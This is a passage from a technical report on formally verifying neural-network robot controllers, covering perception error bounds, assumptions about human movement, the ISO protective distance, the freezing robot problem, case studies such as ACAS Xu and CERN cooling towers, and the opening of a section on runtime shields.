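Suppose the corridor robot's camera error exceeds 0.2 metres with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per frame, and the robot processes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability of at least one excessive error in an hour is therefore at most 36,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 3.6%.

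If the braking proof and the plant model are correct, the robot can violate its requirement only after an excessive error, so the probability of a violation in that hour is also at most 3.6%. The union bound holds even if errors in neighbouring frames are related, which is an advantage over the error table.

But the 3.6% figure doesn't predict how often the robot will hit someone. Most single bad frames would do no harm, because the robot gets a new estimate a tenth of a second later and usually has room to spare. If errors instead come in bursts of fifty frames, the probability of a burst starting in a given hour is only about 0.07%, but the robot is then blind for five seconds. In either case, the proof doesn't cover what happens after the bound fails.

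The ceiling also rises with time. It reaches 29% over an eight-hour shift and passes 100% after 28 hours, at which point it no longer rules anything out. A hundred robots working eight hours each can be expected to make about 29 excessive errors a day.

The figure of 10⁻⁶ is also an average over the conditions in which it was measured, so the error rate in a particular hour can be much higher. The average would be the same if all the excessive errors came in the one hour in a thousand when the sun shines straight down the corridor, at a rate of one in a thousand frames. The robot would then make 36 excessive errors in that hour, on average.

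Such a low rate is also hard to establish. The general formula that Li, Yang and colleagues use gives n = −ln δ/(2ε²) samples for a margin ε and a probability δ of being wrong. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, n is 1.5 trillion images, or about 4,700 years of video. For rare failures, the formula gives a far larger number than necessary, and three million independent images without a failure would support the same claim with 95% confidence. That is 83 hours of video if every frame counts as independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If only one frame every ten seconds counts, collecting the images would take almost a year, and a new version of the vision network may require fresh data.

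### Transformers and policies with billions of parameters

Closed-loop verifiers still work with small networks, such as the ARCH competition's controllers, which have at most a thousand neurons. For the colour version of the braking car, Akinwande and colleagues used a network with 98,000 parameters to estimate distance. They also tried two networks that use attention, the central operation in transformers, and gave each of the three networks about ten processor-hours.

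| Network that estimates distance | Parameters | Average error | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.38 m | 120 |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 0.38 m | 55 |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 0.17 m | 10 |

The network with the most accurate estimates was by far the slowest to verify, at about an hour per cell. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the image, and the researchers say that finding efficient bounds for it is an open problem.

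Cai and colleagues had already tried to verify a transformer version of the braking car that receives ten commands a second. Its generator and controller together have 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers. They proved the same property, that the car stops before it reaches the vehicle ahead, for 5,707 of the 10,000 cells. Simulations found failures in 3,517 cells, and the other 7.8% remained undecided. At twenty commands a second, Akinwande and colleagues found that the verification problem that uses the original colour generator no longer fits in an H100's memory.

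Current general-purpose robot policies are much larger. Many are vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction and return movements. Among those from 2025, Hugging Face's SmolVLA, which its developers kept small on purpose, has about 450 million parameters, and Nvidia's GR00T N1 has about 2.2 billion. Helix, from the humanoid-robot company Figure, combines a 7-billion-parameter model that interprets the scene with an 80-million-parameter network that produces the movements. Compared with the largest network in the table, Helix's movement network alone is 46 times the size, and GR00T N1 is about 1,300 times the size. All three policies are also larger than the competition's 138-million-parameter image classifier, which tools checked in isolation. A humanoid also has dozens of joints, each with an angle and a speed, whereas the braking car has just two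 state variables.

Results for transformers that estimate a distance don't apply to diffusion policies. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and runs its network several times, turning them step by step into a planned movement. A verifier would have to treat ten runs as one network ten times as deep. It would also have to cover the random numbers as extra inputs, and a plan of sixteen moves for twenty joints starts from 320 of them.

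Error tables and perception contracts avoid the problem of size, but they need an estimate that someone can compare with the true value, such as the gap to a bed. A policy that turns images directly into movements may never produce such an estimate. A developer could still use a laser scanner to find the true gap and measure how often the policy's commands break the braking rule. The proof would then cover the rule, and the evidence for the policy would be the measured rate.

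## What a proof must assume about people

The corridor robot's braking certificate relies on a parked bed staying where it is, but a visitor walks, and no equation of motion predicts her next step. In the claim from the first section, people belong to W, the set of disturbances, so the proof covers only the behaviour that whoever defined W chose to include.

Suppose a visitor is walking along the corridor at 1.2 metres a second, and the verifier must determine where she could be one second from now. The table below shows three common kinds of answer. The first row uses a speed from current safety standards, and the numbers in the other two are only illustrations.

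| Assumption | Where she could be after one second | Area | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moves in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s | A circle of radius 1.6 m | 8.0 m² | The moving robot never touches her, if she is no faster than that |
| She keeps to a rule: forward at up to 1.6 m/s, sideways at up to 0.3 m/s | A strip 1.6 m long and 0.6 m wide | 1.0 m² | The same, if she keeps to the rule |
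| She behaves like earlier visitors, 95% of whom were within 0.4 m of the predicted position | A circle of radius 0.4 m | 0.5 m² | She is in the circle with a probability of at least 95%, if she resembles those visitors |

A smaller region gives the robot more room to drive, but the proof then covers less of what the visitor might do.

### The protective distance

Industrial robots that work beside people already use the first assumption. A scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that person could reach it. The smallest separation at which it can still stop in time is the protective distance. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the formula as

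S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are the distance the person covers until the robot has stopped, the distance the robot covers before it reacts, and its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor's boundary before the sensor responds. The last two terms allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

In one hypothetical case, a person approaches a robot at 1.6 metres a second while it moves towards her at 1 metre a second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake.

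- The person walks for 0.4 seconds and covers 0.64 metres.
- The robot covers 0.10 metres before it reacts.
- While braking it averages half its speed, so it covers another 0.15 metres.

The total is 0.89 metres, before any allowance for reach or sensor error. At this distance, the person reaches the robot just as it stops. To keep the half metre that the corridor robot's property requires, the robot would have to start braking at 1.39 metres.

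The formula and the speed both match the current standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that ISO moved the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, into a binding annex of ISO 10218-2, its 2025 standard for industrial robot cells. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855, a more general machinery standard, instead multiplies the person's speed by the total response time and adds a term for the machine's movement, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025). With the numbers above, that gives 0.64 + 0.25 metres, again 0.89.

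The standard uses 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching arm. If 2.0 gives a distance of more than half a metre, the designer may use 1.6 instead, as long as the distance stays at least half a metre. Here 2.0 gives 1.05 metres, so the designer may use 1.6.

Slow sensors and weak brakes increase the distance quickly. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* describes a large robot arm whose laser scanner produced 4.8 images a second. It assumes a stopping time of 0.512 seconds, the value for full speed and full load. At its top speed of 2 metres a second, the arm would need almost 2.1 metres, even if the computer processed the images instantly. The corridor robot drives at 1.5 metres a second and takes 1.5 seconds to brake. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, it needs 3.84 metres, two thirds of which comes from the person's walking. Better brakes would shorten this distance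 far more than a tighter proof about the network would.

A learned controller can also affect the stopping time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a walking humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and its point in the stride. The study therefore uses the longest stopping time measured, and does not claim the resulting distance is certified.

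### Who the standard speeds describe

The figure of 1.6 metres a second is a convention about walking adults, and people can move much faster. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13855, 2024) leaves out running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. ISO's *Robotics* (ISO 10218-2, 2025) deals with workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and that admit only working adults. A hospital corridor has patients, visitors and children, so a developer can use the formula there but has to justify the speed separately.

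Suppose a child runs at 3 metres a second towards the robot in the worked example. The robot detects the child 0.89 metres away and reacts as designed. They collide about 0.23 seconds later, while the robot is still moving at almost 0.6 metres a second. The proof was correct, but it assumed that people approach more slowly than this. Allowing for 3 metres a second would raise the protective distance to 1.45 metres.

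Designers sometimes assume that people move more slowly than the standard walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, a 2026 study of a robot arm, assumed a maximum human speed of 0.8 metres a second because the working space was small. With a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds, the separation distance has to include 18 centimetres for the person's movement. The standard walking speed would double that to 37 centimetres.

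Neither assumption covers a person hidden from the sensor. If someone steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead, the separation is already too small when the scanner first detects her. A proof for a corridor with doors would have to assume that someone could be behind each one, and the robot would have to slow down every time it approached one.

### The freezing robot

The protective distance also determines how fast the robot may drive when the nearest person is a given distance away. If it always brakes as hard as in the worked example, it may drive at 0.65 metres a second with somebody 0.6 metres away, but at only 0.27 metres a second at 0.4 metres, where the standard's arm speed applies. Below 0.2 metres it must stand still. Any allowance for sensor error lowers these speeds. Real installations often use something simpler. The robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation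 Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) have an outer warning field, where the robot's speed falls linearly as the person gets closer, and an inner protective field, where it stops.

How often this matters depends on how dense the crowd is. If people are scattered at random with one person per ten square metres, the chance that nobody is within 0.89 metres of the robot's centre is about 78%. With one person per square metre, it is about 8%, so the robot would rarely reach full speed.

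Planning ahead makes the problem worse. After one second, the worst-case circle around a single visitor is 3.2 metres wide, wider than many corridors. A robot that won't enter any place a person might reach has nowhere to go. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, named this the freezing robot problem. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, adds that a usable path usually exists.

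Trautman and Krause argue that better predictions won't solve this, because the problem has little to do with the individual predictions or their uncertainty. Suppose two visitors walk side by side towards the robot and fill the corridor. Even if the robot predicts exactly how they would walk if it weren't there, it finds no gap. But one visitor would probably drop behind the other to let it through. The planner misses this because it predicts the visitors' paths before choosing its own.

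Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, built a planner that models people and robot as cooperating to avoid each other, and evaluated robot navigation in 488 runs through dense crowds. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, instead used trial and error to train a local steering policy that accounts for this cooperation. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a learned policy picks a group of pedestrians going the robot's way and follows them. The researchers report less freezing than with other methods, and tried the robot in a museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka. These methods make robots more useful in crowds, but a good record in such trials doesn't prove that every pedestrian will cooperate.

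*Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, calls the problem an ongoing challenge. In *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments*, Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that people slow service robots down by triggering avoidance manoeuvres. Their planner predicts where crowds will form and routes the robot around them, which is sensible for a museum tour but less useful in a ward with only one corridor.

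It is hard to say how much worse robots perform in crowds. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations don't report controlled crowd densities or tests at densities beyond those used in development. Their results are therefore hard to compare, and a robot that works in a half-empty hall might freeze in a full one.

Factory tasks are easier to measure because the robot repeats the same job. Conventional equipment reacts to any moving object, but Bricher and Müller used cameras and neural networks to recognise people and slowed the robot according to their distance. This shortened the work cycle by up to 15%. The experiment covered one screwing task with few participants, and the researchers stress that their setup isn't a certified safety system. The 15% is only the time saved by better sensing, so it doesn't measure all the time lost by keeping a distance.

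### Assuming that people keep to rules

Road traffic would freeze too if drivers allowed for everything physically possible, because any oncoming car could swerve across the line. Drivers assume that others mostly keep to their lanes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns such assumptions into formulas.

One of its rules sets the distance to the car in front. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second. The car behind may take half a second to react, during which it could still be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, and it then brakes at 4. RSS assumes a limit on how hard the car in front can brake, say 8 metres per second squared. The car behind needs up to 65.4 metres to stop, and the car in front travels at least 25 metres while braking, so a gap of 40.4 metres is enough. Without that limit, the car in front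 could stop instantly, for instance by hitting a lorry, and the gap would have to be 65.4 metres.

The proof therefore shows only that a car that follows the rules doesn't cause a collision if everybody stays within the limits. The car may still be involved in one when somebody else breaks the rules. The proof also doesn't establish what the limits should be.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard for road vehicles, IEEE 2846, lists the assumptions that a safety model must at least consider. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian near the road. A driver could allow for the pedestrian suddenly jumping sideways into traffic, or rely on experience of what is reasonably foreseeable. A companion document, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, gives guidance on finding values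 for the limits on assumed behavior in a particular scenario.

In the hospital, a rule limiting how fast people move sideways would greatly reduce the distance a proof must allow for. If a visitor beside the robot drifts towards it at no more than 0.3 metres a second, she comes at most 12 centimetres closer in the 0.4 seconds the robot needs to react and stop, compared with 64 centimetres under the worst-case assumption. But corridors have no traffic code, and a visitor who turns round because she has missed her ward breaks the rule without doing anything unreasonable. Such rules are easier to defend where the people are trained staff.

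### Learning the region from data

The third approach measures how people move. Conformal prediction applies to people the ranking argument that Geng and colleagues used for camera errors. Suppose a developer predicts where each of 999 recorded visitors will be one second later, then ranks the errors from smallest to largest. If a new visitor comes from the same source, a circle around their predicted position with the 950th error as its radius has at least a 95% chance of containing them. This holds even if the prediction model is poor, but a poor model produces a large circle.

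The hundred-robot fleet from the first section has twenty thousand encounters a day, so at 5% the visitor could leave the circle in up to a thousand of them. Most of these would be harmless, since the visitor may well step away from the robot. Reducing the 5% to one in a million by the same argument requires at least 999,999 recorded visitors, and the circle is then as large as the largest error among them. With ten people around the robot and a 5% allowance for each, the guaranteed probability that all ten stay within their circles falls to 50%.

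A more basic difficulty is that people react to robots differently from how they react to each other. For this reason, *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) criticises earlier work for calibrating on simulations that contain only humans. Recording people around a robot only partly solves the problem. If the new circles make the robot more hesitant, visitors may start walking in front of it, and the recorded data will no longer describe their behaviour. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift, meaning that the robot itself causes the change in the data.

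Both papers respond by repeating the calibration. The interaction-aware method first makes a plan as if its predictions were exact, then simulates how people would react to that plan, computes new circles from the simulation and plans again. Binny and Dixit give conditions under which their version of this loop converges. Presumably the loop settles when people's reaction to each change is weaker than the change itself, and keeps oscillating otherwise. When the people are simulated, the guarantee also depends on how closely they resemble real people.

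### Counting the people

Each person adds four state variables. With each variable divided into ten slices, one person gives 10⁴ cells, two people give 10⁸, and n people give 10⁴ⁿ. The table assumes a fast verifier that checks a million cells a second, and it leaves out the robot's own variables.

| People | Joint states | Time for joint states | Time for one person at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
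| 2 | 10⁸ | 100 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 3 | 10¹² | 12 days | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years | 0.05 seconds |

The last column is possible because the worst-case assumption lets a verifier check each person separately. A person's circle contains every position she could reach at up to 1.6 metres a second, whatever anybody else does. If the robot's planned motion stays clear of her circle, the motion is safe with respect to her and the verifier can move on to the next person, so ten people require ten checks. The protective distance also relies on this property, because a robot that can stop in time for the nearest person can stop for everyone farther away, provided the same speed limit applies to them all.

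However, the separate checks must all concern the same robot motion. Suppose one person stands to the left of the robot's path and another to the right. The robot could avoid the first by swerving right and the second by swerving left, so each check passes on its own, but no single swerve avoids both people. If the robot always responds by braking in a straight line, every check concerns that same motion, and the separate proofs can be combined. This is one reason the shields described in a later section usually keep a stopping manoeuvre in reserve.

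### When people make room

Checking people separately remains valid when they interact, as long as each person's circle includes every possible reaction. But circles that large make the robot freeze. To shrink them, the verifier has to account for people making room, and each person's circle then depends on the robot and on everyone else nearby. For example, a visitor may step aside for the robot only if the nurse next to her moves first.

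The verifier then has to consider people together again. Ten people form 45 pairs, each with 10⁸ joint states, so checking every pair would take about an hour and a quarter at a million states a second. But checking only pairs misses chains of three or more people, such as a visitor waiting for a nurse who is waiting for a patient in a wheelchair.

Planners can be more selective than verifiers because a planner looks for a good joint movement of robot and crowd, while a verifier has to cover all the bad ones. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) divides these joint movements into free regions, whose number grows as 2ⁿ for n people. That is also the number of ways the robot can get past them if it can pass each person on either side, and for ten people it is only 1,024.

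An engineer could keep the separate checks by assuming, for example, that every person who sees the robot clears a path for it within two seconds, whatever the others do. Each person's region then doesn't depend on her neighbours, but the proof fails for a patient who is looking at his phone or can't move his drip stand.

A safer design uses the cooperative model to choose the route and the worst-case circles to limit the speed. The robot can then head for a gap that it expects to open, slowly enough to stop if the gap stays closed. It freezes less, since the planner no longer rejects a path merely because somebody could block it. But it still has to slow to 0.27 metres a second whenever a person is 40 centimetres away, however confidently the model predicts that she will step aside.

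## Which scenarios can be verified before deployment

The state x, the disturbances W, the property P and the network π in the first section's claim lead to five conditions for a useful offline proof. A developer can use these conditions to judge whether a proof is worth attempting.

1. The state x has few variables. The work grows exponentially with their number.
2. Sensors measure those variables directly. A laser scanner returns a distance, but nobody has a formula for all the images a camera could return at that distance.
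3. The environment is bounded. W has limits, and the people and vehicles around the machine really keep to them.
4. Somebody can write the property P as a formula. "Half a metre from anything ahead" qualifies, but "don't get in the nurses' way" doesn't.
5. The weights of π don't change after the proof. Otherwise the proof is about a controller that no longer runs.

The plant model f needs no condition of its own, since engineers can measure how a robot brakes and include any remaining uncertainty in W. Network size needs no condition either. If a controller has only a few inputs, its designer can round each of them to a grid, and a verifier can then check a network of any size by running it at every grid point.

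The conditions don't guarantee a proof. The spacecraft-docking benchmark meets all five, and no tool in the 2026 competition could prove its requirement.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it gives one of five instructions: "clear of conflict", or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. Its designers started with a table rather than a neural network, computing a score for every instruction in each of 120 million situations. Seven variables describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous instruction.

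Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain why designers wanted to replace the table. Even after they had thinned it out by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for the computers already certified for aircraft, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. A network with about 600,000 parameters reproduced the table in 2.4 megabytes but took fifty times as long to compute an answer. This was too slow because the system may have to deal with thirty other aircraft within one second.

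The researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous instructions. Only one network runs at a time, and the system was 3% faster than the table. In ten million simulated encounters, it was about as safe as the table, with 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.47. The networks were kept small because old aircraft computers are slow, and this happened to make them small enough to verify.

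*Reluplex* (2017), the paper with the NP-completeness proof, checked ten properties of these 300-neuron networks. The table shows six of those properties.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" with an aircraft straight ahead (two versions) | Proved for 42 networks each | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| "Strong right" if an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved for the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
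| A good score for "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 | 4.6 days |
| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | Undecided | – |
| After "weak left" at a large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated | 11 hours |

Three of the other properties held. The fourth failed in 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous instruction. The tool used rounded arithmetic, so even the proofs weren't strictly guaranteed. Verifiers have improved a great deal since, and the winner of the 2025 competition decided every question about these networks.

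However, all these properties concern a single pass through a network, and none of them requires the two aircraft to miss each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that they do. Their assumptions favour the system: the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the system's own aircraft follows every instruction at once. They define a near-collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation. Their method works backwards from there:

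1. Round the state to a grid before it reaches the network.
2. Divide all near-collisions into pieces. Four positions, 11 speeds of one aircraft, 12 of the other, 240 headings, five previous instructions and two kinds of vertical motion make 1,267,200 pieces.
3. For each piece, compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Run the networks on the grid points there, and keep only those at which a network gives the instruction that leads to the near-collision.
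4. Repeat this until no states are left, in which case the piece is safe, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin. In that case the system has allowed a near-collision from start to finish.

The search usually found a failure in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one encounter, a faster aircraft approaches from behind while the slower one is already leaving its path, and the system turns the slower one back into it. In another, the instruction changes from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the other aircraft passes directly behind, where its measured direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump is probably the cause.

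The failures do not contradict anything *Reluplex* proved. A network may always command a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead, but the turn can still come too late for a slow aircraft or be in the wrong direction.

Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. When the two aircraft also converged vertically, batches of 1.5 million random encounters averaged 0.07 near-collisions, so most batches contained none. Over 150 million such encounters, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet a second in a near-collision, but the backward search found one at 964 feet a second.

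Bak and Tran obtained a safety proof for aircraft that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof applies to a controller that rounds its inputs, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. The analysis also checks the distance only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 feet a second, they get 2,400 feet closer between checks and could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that existing techniques could extend the method to continuous time.

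ACAS Xu meets all five conditions under these assumptions, so its safety could be checked, and the closed loop was found to be unsafe. Teuber and colleagues found the same for six of the eight vertical-advice networks they checked without a time limit. The result concerns an early prototype, not equipment in service.

### Cooling towers at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses towers to cool the water for its Large Hadron Collider. The controller must choose one of three modes (spraying the water with the fan on, spraying it with the fan off, or bypassing the tower) and set the fan speed. The outlet water must stay within strict temperature limits, and the towers should use as little energy as possible.

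Model predictive control does this well by predicting how the towers will behave and solving an optimisation problem at every step, but it needs more memory and computing power than a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer common in industrial plants, can easily provide. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (2023), Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues examined a preliminary network that imitates the optimiser. The network takes three temperatures as inputs and has four hidden layers of eight neurons each.

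The table compares PLCverif, CERN's verifier for PLC programs, with the general-purpose solver Z3 and the network verifier nnenum. The times in the first two rows are averages over several modes or speed ranges.

| Question | Answer | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the network select the different modes? | Yes | 4,932 s | 454 s | under 1 s |
| Can it produce low, medium and high fan speeds? | Yes | 6,162 s | 1,741 s | under 1 s |
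| Does the fan stay between 60% and 100% in ventilation mode? | No | 2,469 s | 1,049 s | can't check |
| Does ventilation continue if all temperatures rise? | No | 144 s | 727 s | under 1 s |
| Is the calculation of the mode free of overflow? | Yes | 11 s | can't check | can't check |
| Does the mode stay the same if the inputs change slightly? | No | 3,517 s | 2,820 s | can't check |

The fan-speed violation is a real fault, and the researchers reproduced it in a simulator of the industrial controller. The last "no" is harmless in itself, because any controller that uses more than one mode has to switch somewhere. Engineers can use those counterexamples to see where the controller switches.

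nnenum was by far the fastest, but the researchers first had to translate the network by hand, drop its final layer and split it in two. The tool therefore couldn't answer questions that involve both the mode and the fan speed. PLCverif is slow, but it analyses the program that the controller will run, so a translation error can't come between the proof and the plant.

They also tried every input. With temperatures in tenths of a degree, over ranges of 5, 4 and 13 degrees, there are 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations. Testing them all took 288 seconds and checked every property at once. If the controller rounds its inputs to tenths of a degree, this amounts to a proof. But a fourth input with a hundred levels would raise the time to eight hours, and a fifth to 33 days. With nine inputs, as many as the corridor robot has, the test would take about nine million years.

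None of the six questions asks whether the towers keep the water within its temperature limits, which is their purpose. That depends on how the water responds over time, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left the closed loop to future work. *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS* (Fink and Fernández Adiego, 2023), a set of slides from CERN's industrial control group, describes the network as "NOT DEPLOYED YET".

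Even a plant with three inputs and no people nearby is therefore not easy to verify, and computing time isn't the main reason. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, describes writing the requirements as a major practical difficulty. A safety engineer states what must not happen, a control engineer turns this into limits on temperatures or speeds, and an expert in formal methods turns the limits into logic. The three use different technical languages and often have to repeat the process several times. The review lists concrete case studies as future work.

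Formal verification is much more advanced for conventional control programs than for learned controllers. According to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), engineers have used the verification tool PLCverif in production since 2019 for safety-critical accelerator programs, and it has found violations that manual review had missed. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes one such program, which keeps staff out of areas with dangerous radiation at the FAIR accelerator in Germany. The program has far too many configurations to test them all. CERN's verification team checked it against formal requirements, and the developers corrected the discrepancies.

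### A small robot among obstacles

The wheeled robot that Amir and colleagues studied is the most similar of the three cases to the corridor robot. Its network receives the seven laser distances and the direction and distance of its target. It then chooses a step forward or a 30-degree turn left or right.

As the first section described, all but two of the 780 trained controllers failed at least one check. Three of the six checks test whether the robot can step into an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right, and the other three test whether it can turn on the spot endlessly. All 260 controllers trained with the DDQN method failed a collision check, compared with 236 of the 260 trained with the PPO method.

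Amir and colleagues wanted to prove that the robot always reaches its target, but they couldn't express this as a formula because the robot has no map. They checked for endless turning instead. A robot can pass that check and still fail to reach its target by driving in a large circle.

For the turning checks, the verifier has to relate the laser readings at one step to those at the next. The researchers simplified this by making each turn 30 degrees, the angle between neighbouring beams. After a turn, six of the seven beams point where their neighbours pointed before, so only one reading is new. This works only if nothing in the room moves, because a person walking past would change the readings even if the robot stood still.

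The study includes no people or other moving objects, and leaves moving objects to future work. Half a metre from the robot, neighbouring beams are 26 centimetres apart, so a standing person's leg can fit between them without changing any reading. The robot could then hit the leg, even though the proof for the network would still be correct.

The checks were still useful for choosing a controller. Both controllers that passed all six checks were trained with PPO, but one requires twice as much distance from an obstacle as the other before it will move forward. A developer who looked only at the collision checks might have picked the more conservative one.

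The results also show why the weights have to stay fixed. Further training can make a controller fail a check it passed earlier, and the success rates wouldn't have revealed this. For each training method, the researchers kept five versions from each of 52 training runs. They found 21 cases with DDQN, and only one with PPO, in which an earlier version passed a turning check and a later one failed it.

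Later studies of the same type of robot go further in some respects. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) adds reachability analysis and allows for small errors in the observations. To do this, the researchers limited the hidden layers to 26 neurons, only ten more than in the 2022 study. They report safety for the states the robot passed through in individual runs, not a proof for a whole operating domain. In *ROVER* (2025), the robot has 24 laser readings, but the verifier has no access to the controller's weights, so the check is probably closer to testing than to an exhaustive proof. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which shares researchers with the 2022 study, adds a shield because a controller may have unsafe regions.

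### Six scenarios compared

The table applies the five conditions to six kinds of machine, assuming each has a learned controller. The gradings are this report's own judgement, not a published classification. "Partly" means a condition holds for part of the task, or under an assumption that will sometimes be false.

| Scenario | Few variables | Measured directly | Bounded environment | Property can be written down | Fixed weights | What could still be proved offline |
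|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | The whole task of keeping a distance, if the car ahead stays within assumed limits |
| Robot behind a fence | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The logic that stops the robot when someone opens the gate |
| Hospital corridor robot | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Braking in time for anyone who moves no faster than an assumed speed |
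| Pavement delivery robot | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Stopping within the distance that its laser scanner measures as clear |
| Driverless taxi | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Following distances and emergency braking, given a correct list of nearby objects |
| Household humanoid | No | No | No | No | No | A separate component that limits the speed and force of the joints |

Which conditions a scenario fails matters more than how many "yes" entries it has. A developer can freeze the weights between releases, and can assume a limit on a camera's error instead of modeling the camera. Having too many variables is harder to fix, because the computation grows exponentially with their number and extra computers help little. The developer then has to find a smaller part of the task with fewer variables, and the last column lists such parts.

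Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, is the best candidate for verification before deployment. Three tools verified the competition's version within seconds. Its environment is only partly bounded, because a driver from the next lane can cut in closer than in any starting state the proof covers.

An arm with six joints has twelve state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so a full proof for the robot behind a fence would be about as large as the quadrotor's. But the fence makes most of it unnecessary. If the arm always stops before anyone can reach it, the network can be any size, and a mistake by the network damages goods rather than people. The stopping logic is a conventional program much like the one that keeps staff away from the particle beams. The proof also relies on the fence being strong enough to stop anything the arm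 might throw.

The corridor robot's braking can be modelled with only two variables, and a proof can cover visitors one at a time under worst-case assumptions about each. Whether the assumed speed is reasonable depends on the ward. A pavement delivery robot has a similar job, but it also has to recognise kerbs and traffic lights with a camera, and it meets dogs, cyclists and running children. A proof that it can stop within the clear distance also doesn't help much when it is halfway across a road, where stopping is unsafe.

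Traffic law gives a driverless taxi one advantage over the pavement robot by setting rules for the people around it. Proving that the taxi obeys its distance rules is as easy as it is for adaptive cruise control. However, the proof starts from a list of the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians, which the taxi has to compile with cameras and very large neural networks. The proof doesn't guarantee the safety of any pedestrian missing from that list.

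The household humanoid fails every condition. It has dozens of joints, relies on cameras, works among children and pets, and may learn new chores after delivery. Nobody can write "tidy the kitchen without hurting anyone" as a formula. A developer could still prove that a simple component between the network and the motors always keeps the arms' speed and force within set limits, which would make many collisions less serious. But the component can't simply switch off the motors when something goes wrong, because a humanoid without power may fall on the person next to it.

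## Checking each action while the robot runs

An offline proof has to cover every state the robot could ever be in, which is one reason it isn't feasible for a household humanoid. Online verification uses the fact that a running robot is in only one state at a time, which its sensors can roughly identify. A program on the robot, called a shield, checks each action just before the motors carry it out and replaces any action it can't prove safe.

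### A short motion and a stop

It isn't enough to check the next action alone. The robot in the first section that drove at 1.5 metres a second with a bed 0.8 metres ahead would have got through the next tenth of a second without a collision, but it could no longer stop in time. A shield therefore checks each action together with a way to end it safely:

1. The network proposes an action, and a planner turns it into a short intended motion.
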